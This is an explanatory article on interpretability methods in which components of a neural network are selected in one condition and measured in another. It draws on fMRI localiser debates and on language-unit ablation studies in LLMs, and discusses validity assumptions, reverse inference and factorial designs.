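# Finding a neural network component in one condition and recording it in another: methods, controls and validity

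## What the two-condition design is and where it comes from

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by reading and altering the numbers inside it. Many interpretability studies use two sets of inputs. Researchers run the network on one set to find the parts that seem to serve some ability, then measure those same parts while the network processes the other set. Neuroscientists developed this design for brain scanning and debated it for years before anyone applied it to language models.

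### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, also called blocks. LLaMA-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers.

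Each layer computes something from the list at a token and adds the result to that list instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 20, unless something in between has cancelled it.

Attention heads and feed-forward networks do the adding. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and outputs a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In effect it decides which earlier tokens to draw on and copies information from them. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads; the feed-forward network works on each token by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, suppose x is the residual stream at one token on its way into a layer, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the layer's n attention heads, and f is the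 feed-forward network. Then

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

x″ = x′ + f(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Since each head enters as one term in a sum, a researcher can read that term separately or take it away.

A unit is a single position in one of these lists, for example the 700th number in the residual stream after layer 12. A component is any part a researcher can single out and read, whether an attention head, a unit, or a set of either. Its activation is the number or numbers it outputs at a given token of a given input.

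Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret, so researchers also use tools such as probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from activations. For example, a researcher could record one head's activation on each of 1,000 sentences, half in the past tense and half in the present, and train a probe on 800 of them to predict the tense. If the probe gets most of the other 200 right, the head's activations contain information about tense. But the probe isn't part of the network, so the network itself may not use that information.

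Ablation tests whether the network uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the network now does worse. Activation patching, a more specific test, replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Italy is" with Rome. The researcher saves a component's activation from the Italy run, then runs the France prompt again with the saved activation inserted at the matching token. If the answer changes to Rome, the component was passing on information about the country, which is what differs between the two prompts.

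### Selecting in one condition, measuring in another

A condition is a defined set of inputs, instructions or model versions under which the researcher runs the network. In the two-condition design, the researcher selects components in a localising condition and measures them in a recording condition.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the components that a model uses to look up facts behave when a user tells it to lie. The localising condition could be a few hundred questions that the model answers truthfully from a supplied document, with the same questions and an irrelevant document as the control. Twelve attention heads stand out. The researcher notes their positions (layer 14, head 3, and so on) and makes no further changes to the list. The recording condition uses new questions, new documents and an instruction to answer falsely. The researcher records only those twelve heads and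 some comparison heads, and checks whether the twelve behave as they did in the localising condition.

The closed list separates this design from an ordinary search. A model of LLaMA-3-8B's size has about a thousand attention heads, and a researcher who searched all of them for a difference between honest and dishonest answers would find some that differ. But those heads might have nothing to do with looking up facts, and a few would rank highest by chance. Selecting the heads beforehand specifies what the researcher is measuring. It also assumes constancy of function, meaning that a head that does a certain job in the localising condition still does that job in the recording condition.

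### Localisers in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, used it to look for tissue that responds to faces. In 12 of their 15 subjects, pictures of faces produced a significantly stronger response than pictures of everyday objects in one area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher and her colleagues marked out this area in each person individually, then ran several new tests of face specificity inside it. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, judged that the paper's impact came less from its particular findings than from the method it promoted and the picture of the mind that came out of it.

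The preliminary scan is now known as a functional localiser. The usual form is a contrast localiser, which compares target inputs that call on the ability being studied with closely matched control inputs that do not. The contrast can be more complex than faces against objects. For example, to find regions for reasoning about other people's minds, neuroscientists compare stories in which a character holds a false belief with stories about pictures that contain false information. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes this comparison before applying the same idea to language models.

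An alternative to a localiser scan is to stretch every brain to fit a standard template and compare the same coordinates across people. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, explain that this works badly because brains differ in shape and functional regions do not land in the same place after the stretching. The primary visual cortex, for example, lies along the same groove in everyone, yet its template coordinates differ from person to person. Saxe and colleagues compare a functional region to the Gulf Stream, whose path can shift by a hundred kilometres, so an oceanographer has to find the current before sampling it. *Ultra-high resolution imaging of laminar thickness in face-selective cortex in autism* reports standard deviations of 4 to 7 millimetres along each axis for the template coordinates of one face-selective region.

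A difference of a few millimetres in where a brain region is drawn can change a result. When Saxe and colleagues defined the face area from group-aligned data, its response to faces was weaker than when they defined it person by person, and its response to everything else tended to be stronger, because the group region included neighbouring tissue. EvLab, an MIT laboratory that studies language in the brain, gives a more drastic case in *What advantages does this method have for me*. Its researchers use part of the data to select the voxels that respond more to sentences than to non-words, then measure those voxels on the rest of the data and on a spatial memory task. The language voxels show no response to the memory task. A group-level region would have led to a fundamentally different conclusion, because language-selective and general-purpose tissue sit close together in Broca's area.

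Saxe and colleagues also made a statistical argument that applies almost unchanged to neural networks. Testing a hypothesis in a few regions instead of in every voxel removes most of the need to correct for multiple comparisons. In a database they cited, 49% of the 1,705 imaging articles that reported any p-value for a brain location reported only uncorrected ones. This approach also prevents what they called "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches for the voxel with the largest difference between two tasks and then presents that same difference as the finding. Noise that contributed to the voxel's selection also inflates the reported difference.

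One of their examples has the full two-condition form. A localiser contrasting bodies with objects found a body-selective region in each person. In the main experiment, subjects saw body parts either from their own viewpoint or from someone else's. Three neighbouring regions responded robustly to pictures of bodies, but only the body-selective region on the right side responded more to someone else's viewpoint. The effect was too small for a whole-brain analysis of twelve people to detect. Groups in Wales and the United States both found it, with different pictures and scanners, because both had located the region by its function.

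*Divide and conquer* was a reply to a critique of the method. Friston and Henson (2006) answered in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* that the matter would be settled only by the practice of imaging neuroscientists, not by the exchange. Saxe and colleagues granted that anatomy may be the only option for some comparisons, such as those between patients and healthy people. They also noted that a localiser can reliably pick out a patch of tissue that turns out to respond to a wide range of tasks, and that such a patch is still a useful landmark even if it has no single function.

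Two runs of the same language model need no alignment, because layer 14, head 3 is the same component in both. The problem of coordinates returns with separately trained models, where heads at the same address have no special relation to each other. A localiser is then again a way to say what counts as the same part.

### A worked case: *The LLM Language Network*

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the localiser that neuroscientists use for the human language system to 18 language models, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They recorded and ablated the language units in ten of these models.

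For the localising condition, the team gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". The sentences and strings came from the brain studies, where a person typically gets 96 of them in a session. Models break non-words into more tokens than familiar words, so the team cut every input to at most twelve tokens. This kept the two sets comparable in length, though it presumably left fewer complete non-words than words.

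They then read the residual stream at the output of every layer, at the last token. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total. For each unit they calculated a t-value for how much stronger its activation was on sentences than on non-words (the difference in means relative to the variation among items), and the highest-ranking units became the model's "language network". The top 1% is 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B and 368 in Gemma-2B. Brain researchers use a similar cut-off. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* takes the top 10% of voxels by t-value within each of five left-hemisphere zones where language responses usually fall, whereas the language-model version ranks the units of all layers together.

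Sentences differ from non-word strings in many ways at once. They contain real words and grammar, they mean something, and they use more familiar tokens. A unit could pass the localiser on any of these grounds. The recording conditions take some of them apart:

| Recording condition | Real words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences | yes | yes |
| Scrambled words | yes | no |
| Sentences with invented content words | no | yes |
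| Scrambled non-words | no | no |
| Arithmetic equations, C++ code, random characters | not language | not language |

None of the sentences or non-words here had appeared in the localiser. In the human language network, activity is strongest for sentences, lower for scrambled words and for sentences with invented words, and weakest for scrambled non-words. The selected units, averaged over the ten models, showed a similar pattern. They also responded more to natural language than to arithmetic, code or random characters of matched length. Units picked at random had a different profile, which is evidence that the pattern was not just a property of the residual stream as a whole.

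The recordings therefore serve more than one purpose. The new sentences and non-words are used to check that the original contrast holds on fresh items, which is close to a replication. Scrambled words and invented words provide some evidence about what the units respond to, and arithmetic and code are used to test whether the response is specific to language.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the units and tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks that includes judging sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, and repeated this three times. The scores below are percentages averaged over the three test sets.

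| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% of language units ablated | Top 1% of language units ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
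| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Across the ten models, the mean score fell from 73.3 to 44.8 when the top 1% of language units were ablated, and to 70.9 when a random 1% were ablated. Each BLiMP item is a choice between two sentences, so guessing scores 50, and several of the ablated models scored within a few points of that. The damage also showed in ordinary text. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units produced "foxfool" and then repeated "fool", while the randomly ablated version correctly continued with "jumps over the lazy dog".

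The size of the effect varies widely between models. Ablating 0.125% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than two. Ablating the same number of random units in Gemma-2B lowered its score by more than nine points. These random units were not deliberately matched to the selected ones in layer or activation size. A unit in this study is a position in the residual stream, so ablating it after layer 20 removes what all the layers up to that point had added there. This is a much blunter intervention than silencing one attention head. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not state what value they gave the ablated units.

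AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the exercise for two other human brain networks, this time in ten instruction-tuned models. One localiser contrasted 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones to find units for demanding reasoning. The other contrasted ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The results were much less consistent. By their count, three models had specialised reasoning units and four had specialised theory-of-mind units.

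Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct shows both outcomes. Ablating the units picked out by the arithmetic localiser lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 40.3% to 32.1%, while random ablation left it at 41.6%. Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered its score on false-belief questions from 50.7% to 17.8%, but random ablation lowered it to 17.8% too. On the companion questions, where the character's belief is true, both ablated versions scored above 96%, up from 86%. Almost any damage of this size seems to have pushed the model towards one kind of answer.

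Later papers have adopted the method. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) contrasts sentences with non-words in a multimodal model called Topo-Omni and finds a language-selective set of 622 units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) tests the ablation result more stringently, with models of up to 90 billion parameters and an extra baseline of the units least active during the task.

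### Three questions about the recording condition

After fixing the list of components, a researcher can ask whether they respond in the recording condition, whether they carry the relevant information there, and whether they serve the same function as in the condition where they were found. Studies often shift between these questions, though each requires different evidence.

Recording a component's activations is enough to tell whether it responds to an input, provided there are other activations to compare them with. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of input, using random units as the comparison.

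The average activation of a set of units does not determine what information they carry. The units can have the same average activation on true and false statements but different patterns, so that a probe easily separates the two. A head may also respond strongly and equally to every item in a condition, in which case its activation can't be used to identify the item. AlKhamissi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used language units to predict human brain activity on held-out sentences. Language units predicted it better than random units when the team used very few units. At 1% of units, the fraction used for their main ablation result, a permutation test found no significant difference in either of two brain datasets.

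It is hardest to establish that the component does the same work in both conditions. Ablation can show that a component matters in both, but ablating a head that copies names in one condition and closing brackets in the other would also hurt performance in both. The language units raise a related difficulty. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails at every task posed in words. Poor performance on arithmetic word problems after such an ablation would not show that language units do arithmetic. Activation patching between the conditions is a closer test. If inserting a head's activation from an honest run into a run where the model is lying brings back the particular fact that the head had looked up, it is reasonable to think the later layers use that head's output in the same way in both.

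## The assumptions that connect the two conditions

When a researcher finds components in one condition and measures them in another, neither dataset supports the conclusion by itself. The conclusion also depends on assumptions, which are easier to see when the inference is written in symbols.

### The inference in symbols

Call the localising condition A and the recording condition B. The researcher runs the network on a sample of inputs from A and stores the activations, D_A. A selection rule R, such as "take the twelve heads with the largest t-values", turns these data into a set of components S:

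S = R(D_A)

The researcher then runs the network on a sample of inputs from B, stores the activations D_B, and calculates a value v from those of the selected components:

v = M(S, D_B)

Here M could be the mean activation or the accuracy of a probe. Finally, the researcher makes a claim about a function F, for example that the model still looks up the true answer when a user has told it to lie. Because neither formula includes F, the researcher has to assume that S performs F in both A and B, and that v rises and falls with F in B.

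Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating such claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. In the lying example, the estimand is how often the model looks up the fact across all inputs in B, while v comes from a few hundred of them. An estimand is identifiable if the evidence rules out other values for it. If it isn't, running more prompts of the same kind won't help, because several explanations will still fit the data equally well. Transportability concerns when a conclusion carries over from one setting to another, here from A to B.

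It also matters whether a study claims that activations predict a behaviour or that they affect it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, h is the activations at some layer and y is whether the model refuses a request. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), a researcher can predict refusal from the activations. Whether changing the activations would change refusal is a separate estimand, p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃ instead of observing it. Activations can predict refusal without affecting it, because an earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both. A contrast localiser and a recording are both observations, so a study that uses only these can support claims about association. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from human vision. Researchers can decode the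 category of the object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises the object.

### What has to hold

The step from v to a claim about F needs at least the following assumptions. Each comes with a case in which it fails.

1. Selection and measurement do not share sampling error. Voxel-sniffing breaks this assumption: if no head responds to lying, the twelve with the largest difference on 50 prompts will still show one on those prompts.
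2. Another sample from A would have given much the same set. Suppose questions about capital cities pick out twelve heads and questions about birth dates pick out twelve others. Then "the lookup heads" is a name for whichever questions the researcher happened to use.
3. The component keeps its function from A to B. A head that copies the answer out of a document in A might copy the word "falsely" out of the instruction in B, with an equally strong activation.
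4. The measurement means the same thing in both conditions. Activations may be larger throughout B because the prompts have a different format, so that every head looks busier. The last token may be a full stop in A and a question mark in B. Or a unit may take high values for true statements in A and low values for them in B, so that a probe trained in A gets the labels backwards.
5. No nuisance feature varies with the target in both conditions. If the target inputs are longer than the controls in A and again in B, a head that responds to length will pass the localiser and then appear to confirm it.
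6. The members of S are alike enough to average. If six heads go up by 2 and six go down by 2, the average doesn't move, although every head responded.

Neuroscientists have measured how unstable a selected set can be. In *Consistency and variability in functional localisers*, Duncan, Pattamadilok and colleagues (2009) scanned 45 people twice in one session on the same task, using a different half of a list of words and pictures each time. They scored the overlap between the two sets of active voxels as twice the number active in both runs, divided by the sum of the numbers active in each, so that identical sets score 1 and sets that share no voxels score 0. The selection was less repeatable with a strict threshold for calling a voxel active, even though a strict threshold can seem more careful. With a lenient threshold, the overlap was 0.64 for the word region and 0.60 for the object region.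 With the strictest threshold, it was about 0.21, and no word region could be found in 8 people and no object region in 18.

A neural network has no scanner noise or head movement, and the same prompt gives essentially the same activations every time, so variation in which units a localiser selects comes from the choice of items and contrast. *On Emergent Social World Models* reports on both, using localisers run on 20 language models. The selected units were systematic and reproducible when the researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the items, though this is a mild test of stability because any two of the remaining sets share eight-ninths of their items. Different suites of localisers could pick out different subnetworks in the same study.

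Controlling for nuisance features can also make a contrast less reliable. Duncan and colleagues had planned to compare words with consonant strings of the same length. This contrast worked across the group but was not reliable in individuals, so they compared words with a blank screen and a fixation cross instead. The new contrast identified a region in every person, but it did not control for the other differences between looking at letters and looking at almost nothing. Researchers who write prompts face the same choice between a loose contrast that selects many components and a tight one that selects only a few, unstable ones.

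More data won't help if a nuisance feature always changes along with the target. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, so no method can recover either one separately. The only remedy is to find inputs where one changes without the other. A mismatch between conditions can also mislead. If length varies with the target in A but the researcher has matched it in B, a head that responds to length will pass the localiser and then show no effect in B. The researcher might conclude that the head stopped performing the target function in B, even though it never performed that function in A.

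In 2006, Friston's group and Saxe's disagreed about averaging, among other things. Friston and Henson held that the average over a region gives an unbiased estimate of its response if, and only if, the response is the same throughout. Saxe and colleagues answered that no sensible researcher assumes this and that anyone can check. The neurons in a region might do the same computation for different parts of the visual field, carry out successive steps of one computation, or perform unrelated functions and merely be close together. Saxe's group cited studies of the fusiform face area in which the pattern across its voxels could distinguish faces from other things but not bottles from shoes, as one would expect if the region is specialised for faces. With twelve attention heads, a researcher can easily check by printing all twelve values beside the average.

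### Reverse inference

Even if all of this holds, active lookup heads are not enough to show that the model is looking something up. Neuroscientists call inferring a process from activity in this way reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained that the practice was widespread and admitted to using it himself. In one example, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

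As a piece of logic this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. From "if the function is running, the region is active" and "the region is active", it doesn't follow that the function is running, because the region might be active for other reasons. It would follow only if the region were active in no other case. But activity can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(F | active) = P(active | F) × P(F) / [P(active | F) × P(F) + P(active | not F) × P(not F)]

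Suppose a set of heads is active in 80% of the cases where a function is running and in 30% of the cases where it isn't, and that before looking, the researcher gives the function a probability of 0.2. Then

P(F | active) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4

In 1,000 inputs, the function runs on 200, and the heads are active on 160 of those. The heads are also active on 240 of the 800 inputs where the function doesn't run. Seeing active heads therefore doubles the probability that the function is running, from 20% to 40% (160 of 400), but the function is still more likely not to be running.

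The result depends heavily on how often the heads are active without the function. Keeping the other two numbers fixed:

| Active without the function | Probability of the function, given activity |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.20 |

In the bottom row the heads are active equally often with and without the function, and the researcher has learned nothing.

Poldrack tried to measure how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language, a popular reverse inference. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube centred on the area, and found it in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If language and no language are equally likely beforehand, activity raises the probability of language from 0.5 to 0.69. The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is 2.3, and values from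 1 to 3 are conventionally considered weak evidence. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre one, which is perhaps a reason to prefer a short list of heads to a long one. Poldrack offered the exercise as a proof of concept, because the rates depend on what researchers chose to study and enter in the database, and its "language" category is broad.

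The two-condition design improves on this because the localiser provides an estimate of both rates, but only for condition A. The controls in A show how often the heads are active on those particular inputs, and B may contain quite different inputs that also don't involve the function. AlKhamissi and colleagues' non-word controls, for instance, gave no rate for computer code. If a set of heads is active on 30% of the controls in A but on 60% of the inputs in B that don't involve the function, a researcher who carries over the first figure will report a probability of 0.4 when the correct value is 0.25. The prior has to come from B as well. Poldrack notes that it always depends on the task. For example, a model answering from a document is more likely to be looking something up than one writing a poem.

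A localiser can also mislabel its components from the start. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* reports that, on each of three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units from a localiser for demanding reasoning did more damage than ablating the units from a theory-of-mind localiser. Activity in the "theory-of-mind units" on a new task would therefore be weak evidence about theory of mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly warns that explaining a component by the inputs that activate it most yields a correlation between input and activation but no causal explanation.

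Researchers can use activations without relying on the label. Henson (2006) described a "forward inference", in which researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories. For example, one theory might hold that a lying model retrieves the true answer and then replaces it, and another that it never retrieves the true answer. If the first is right, the activations in B should resemble those of honest answering up to some layer and then diverge, whereas if the second is right, they should differ from early on. Researchers still have to justify those predictions, but they don't need to assume that activity in a particular head means retrieval.

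### A separate localiser or one crossed experiment

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues, in *A critique of functional localisers*, the paper that began the 2006 exchange in the journal *NeuroImage*, described a localiser as a few cells taken out of a larger experiment that nobody ran in full. The full version is a factorial, or crossed, design, in which the researcher tests every combination of the factors. For the lying example, the factors are the document (relevant or irrelevant) and the instruction (answer honestly or lie). Here are invented mean activations for two heads:

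| | Honest, relevant document | Honest, irrelevant document | Lying, relevant document | Lying, irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

A study with a separate localiser might use the two honest columns to select heads and then record only lying with a relevant document. Both heads pass the localiser with a difference of 6, and both score 7 in the recording. The heads differ only in the last column, which this study would not record. When the model lies, head 1 still scores 6 points higher with a relevant document than with an irrelevant one, while head 2 scores the same with both. In statistics, an interaction is the change in one factor's effect across the levels of another. Here it is (10 − 4) − (7 − 1) = 0 for head 1 and (10 − 4) − (7 − 7) = 6 for head 2.

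Friston and Henson's main objection was that researchers who use a separate localiser implicitly assume that a region's selectivity does not depend on context. In a standard face localiser, people watch for repeated pictures, which may engage different functions from the task in the main experiment. If the main experiment lacks the matching control cells, researchers cannot separate the face-selective part of the response from the part due to the task. Friston and Henson were also annoyed because a journal had just rejected one of Friston's papers, and one reviewer had asked for the region-of-interest approach as "now standard in the field".

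They also argued that measuring one preselected region can't show that a response is specific to it, because the same response might occur in places nobody examined. They added that averaging over functionally matched regions can hide differences in which part of the brain people use for a task. Finally, they argued that the gain in statistical power that Saxe and colleagues claimed for localisers comes from searching a smaller volume, which a whole-brain analysis can do too.

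Saxe and colleagues accepted that a factorial design is the best way to measure an interaction, but they rejected using the same data to find a region and to measure the effect that picked it out. As an example of using separate data, they cited Epstein and Kanwisher's work on a region that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. Epstein and Kanwisher located the region in one experiment, and in a second they showed furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture rearranged at random. They included furnished rooms again to see whether the original effect would recur in new data. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, so the layout of the space seemed to account for the whole effect. Saxe and colleagues also objected that a full factorial design uses scanner time on combinations of no interest, which leaves fewer observations for the ones that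 matter.

Friston and Henson replied that no one would use an effect to guide the search for that same effect. They said researchers should select on one effect and test the others, which are orthogonal to it. In the table, the document effect, averaged over both instructions, weights the four columns +1, −1, +1, −1, and the interaction weights them +1, −1, −1, +1. Multiplying the weights column by column and adding gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, so noise that raises one estimate has no tendency to raise the other. Splitting the data into a localiser and a main experiment would then waste half of it.

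The reply is right for that selection rule, but most two-condition studies select on condition A alone. The selection weights are then +1, −1, 0, 0, and the sum of their products with the interaction weights is 2 instead of 0. This rule favors heads that scored high on the honest prompts by chance. Chance didn't raise their lying scores in the same way, so the document effect seems to shrink when the model lies, and a researcher could mistake this for a loss of function. Measuring the original contrast again on new items, as Epstein and Kanwisher did, fixes the problem. Selecting on the average over both conditions avoids it, but misses heads whose response reverses in B, because the two responses cancel. Averaging also gives a zero sum only if the columns are equally noisy and have equal numbers of items, and a change of scale between A and B would make the noise unequal.

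Saxe and colleagues recommended combining a factorial design with an independent localiser, and there is little reason to do anything else with language models. Their objection about scanner time and the worry about wasting half the data hardly apply when running another thousand prompts takes a few minutes. A researcher can select heads on one set of honest prompts and then run all four combinations on new ones. Recording every head in the model alongside the selected ones addresses Friston and Henson's point about specificity. Sometimes, however, the two factors cannot be crossed. The contrast between sentences and non-words has no obvious counterpart inside C++ code, so a researcher can test whether a language unit responds to code but not whether its preference for sentences survives there.

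Friston and Henson suspected that functionally defined regions would disappear within a few years. The regions did not disappear, although their defenders treat them as provisional. EvLab's *How do functional localizers work?* says that researchers may have to abandon, split or merge some of the laboratory's language regions. EvLab also always adds a whole-brain analysis of each person.

### One function or several

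In Friston and Henson's objection, context modifies a region's function. Some philosophers go further and argue that a region may have different functions in different contexts. In an essay for iCog, the philosopher Burnston uses "absolutism" for the traditional view that successfully localising a function means pairing one brain area with one function. He defends contextualism, the view that areas still differ in what they do, but what each one does depends on what else is going on.

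Burnston's main case is the visual area MT. Its cells respond to particular directions and speeds, so textbooks describe it as the area that represents motion. Over 93% of these cells also represent roughly how far away an object is. Their tuning for distance is independent of their tuning for motion, and many signal distance even when nothing moves. Most also respond to the tilt and slant of surfaces. The same response in MT could therefore stand for motion in one setting and depth in another. Burnston argues that dividing the area into a motion part and a depth part doesn't help, because so many of the cells represent both.

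One objection is that "it depends on the context" predicts nothing. Burnston responds by tying each function to the contexts in which researchers have found it. In a new context, they start with his "minimal hypothesis" that the area does one of the things it is already known to do. They may then find that it does, that it contributes nothing there, or that it does something new, which they add to the list of known functions. Someone running a two-condition study can therefore reasonably start by hypothesizing that function stays the same in B, but should test this.

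An absolutist can respond by describing the function more abstractly. Perhaps the area always performs the same computation, and only the information it works on varies. De Brigard and Gessell, in *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, examine a proposal of this type by Genon and colleagues. The hippocampus contributes to remembering events, finding one's way, imagining the future and detecting novelty, among other things. Genon and colleagues suppose that a single "operation function" underlies all of these and that researchers could discover it by pooling thousands of imaging studies. De Brigard and Gessell think the evidence increasingly suggests that each function involves many regions and each region contributes to many functions, and they doubt that larger databases will overcome this problem. Burnston objects that no single computational model covers everything MT does, and that descriptions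 general enough to cover it all also apply to nearly every other brain area.

Descriptions of attention heads face the same dilemma. "Copies information from earlier tokens" is true of a head in every condition, but it is also true of every other head in the model. "Copies the answer from the document" distinguishes a head, but may not hold when the prompt has no document. Useful descriptions, such as "copies whatever the question asks for", fall between these in generality, and each is a guess about B that the data from A cannot confirm. A contextualist would expect some heads to need two or three such descriptions, while an absolutist would take the need for a second as a sign that the first was poorly formulated. Both would have to check what the head does in B, which limits how much their disagreement matters for study design.

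Function may also stay constant at a level other than the one the researcher recorded. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. A two-condition study that records only a fixed list of heads would miss this. The twelve heads could become inactive in B while twelve others performed the same function, and the researcher would report that the function had disappeared. This risk is greatest when B is a different version of the model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when two models share a mechanism, or of what would make two circuits the same.

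## Selecting components in the first condition

A selection rule scores every component and uses a cut-off to decide which ones to keep. Researchers mostly use four kinds of score. They compare a component's activations on target and control inputs, check which tokens an attention head attends to, compare a head's output with a chosen direction, or alter a component and measure how much the model's output changes. These scores often select different heads in the same model, so the choice of score partly determines what the study is about.

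### Contrast localisers

Suppose a researcher has recorded a unit on n₁ target inputs and n₂ control inputs, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The Welch t-statistic for that unit is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The older Student's t-test assumes that activations vary equally in both sets, which is hard to defend when one set contains sentences and the other contains nonsense. Ranking units by t also favours those with a consistent difference over those with a larger but more variable one. For example, with 100 inputs of each kind, a unit with means of 3 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 has a t of about 4.5. A unit with means of 15 and 10 and a standard deviation of 30 in both sets has a t of only about 1.2, although the difference between its means is five times as large.

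The researcher also has to decide whether to use signed or absolute values. In a brain scan, more signal means more activity, but a unit in the residual stream can be negative, and a large negative value can affect later layers as much as a large positive one. Suppose a unit averages −2 on non-words and −5 on sentences. Ranking by signed t puts it near the bottom, while ranking by the absolute value of t puts it near the top, along with units that respond more to non-words. The researcher could instead take absolute activations before comparing the conditions. This would select the unit, because 5 is greater than 2, but it would miss a unit that averages −3 on non-words and +3 on sentences.

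A cut-off such as "the top 1%" always selects the same number of units, whether or not any of them respond to the contrast. If no unit in LLaMA-3-8B responded, the top 1% of its 131,072 units would still be 1,310 units, each with a t above about 2.3. A fixed cut-off can return an empty list, which is evidence that no unit responds strongly to the contrast. With a cut-off of t = 5, a researcher would expect fewer than one unit to pass by chance.

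Contrasts also exclude components that respond as strongly to the controls as to the targets. In the fact-lookup example, the control pairs the same question with an irrelevant document. If the model searches that document too, the heads that search will score near zero, and the contrast will select only heads that respond to a successful search.

### Attention patterns on artificial text

A head's attention weights directly show which tokens it draws on, so researchers can also select attention heads by where they attend. The best-known example is the induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a text that mentions Ada Lovelace and later has "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace", which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

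In ordinary text a head might attend to "Lovelace" for other reasons, for example because it is a surname. Random tokens remove most of those reasons. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, drew 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeated them in the same order as r′₁ to r′₅₀. For each head they computed

induction score = Σ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) / total attention

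where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the weight the head gives, at the second occurrence of a token, to the token that followed the first occurrence. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always puts 90% of its weight on the right token scores 0.9, while one that spreads its weight evenly over everything so far scores between 0.01 and 0.02.

Artificial text can confuse the model being tested. Gemma tends to get confused by tokens drawn uniformly at random, so Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for an interpretability software library, uses 20 random digits written twice. About six heads attended clearly to the digit 19 places back, which an induction head should copy. Most of the candidates began doing this a digit or two into the second copy, so a score averaged over the whole copy slightly understates how strongly they attend to that digit.

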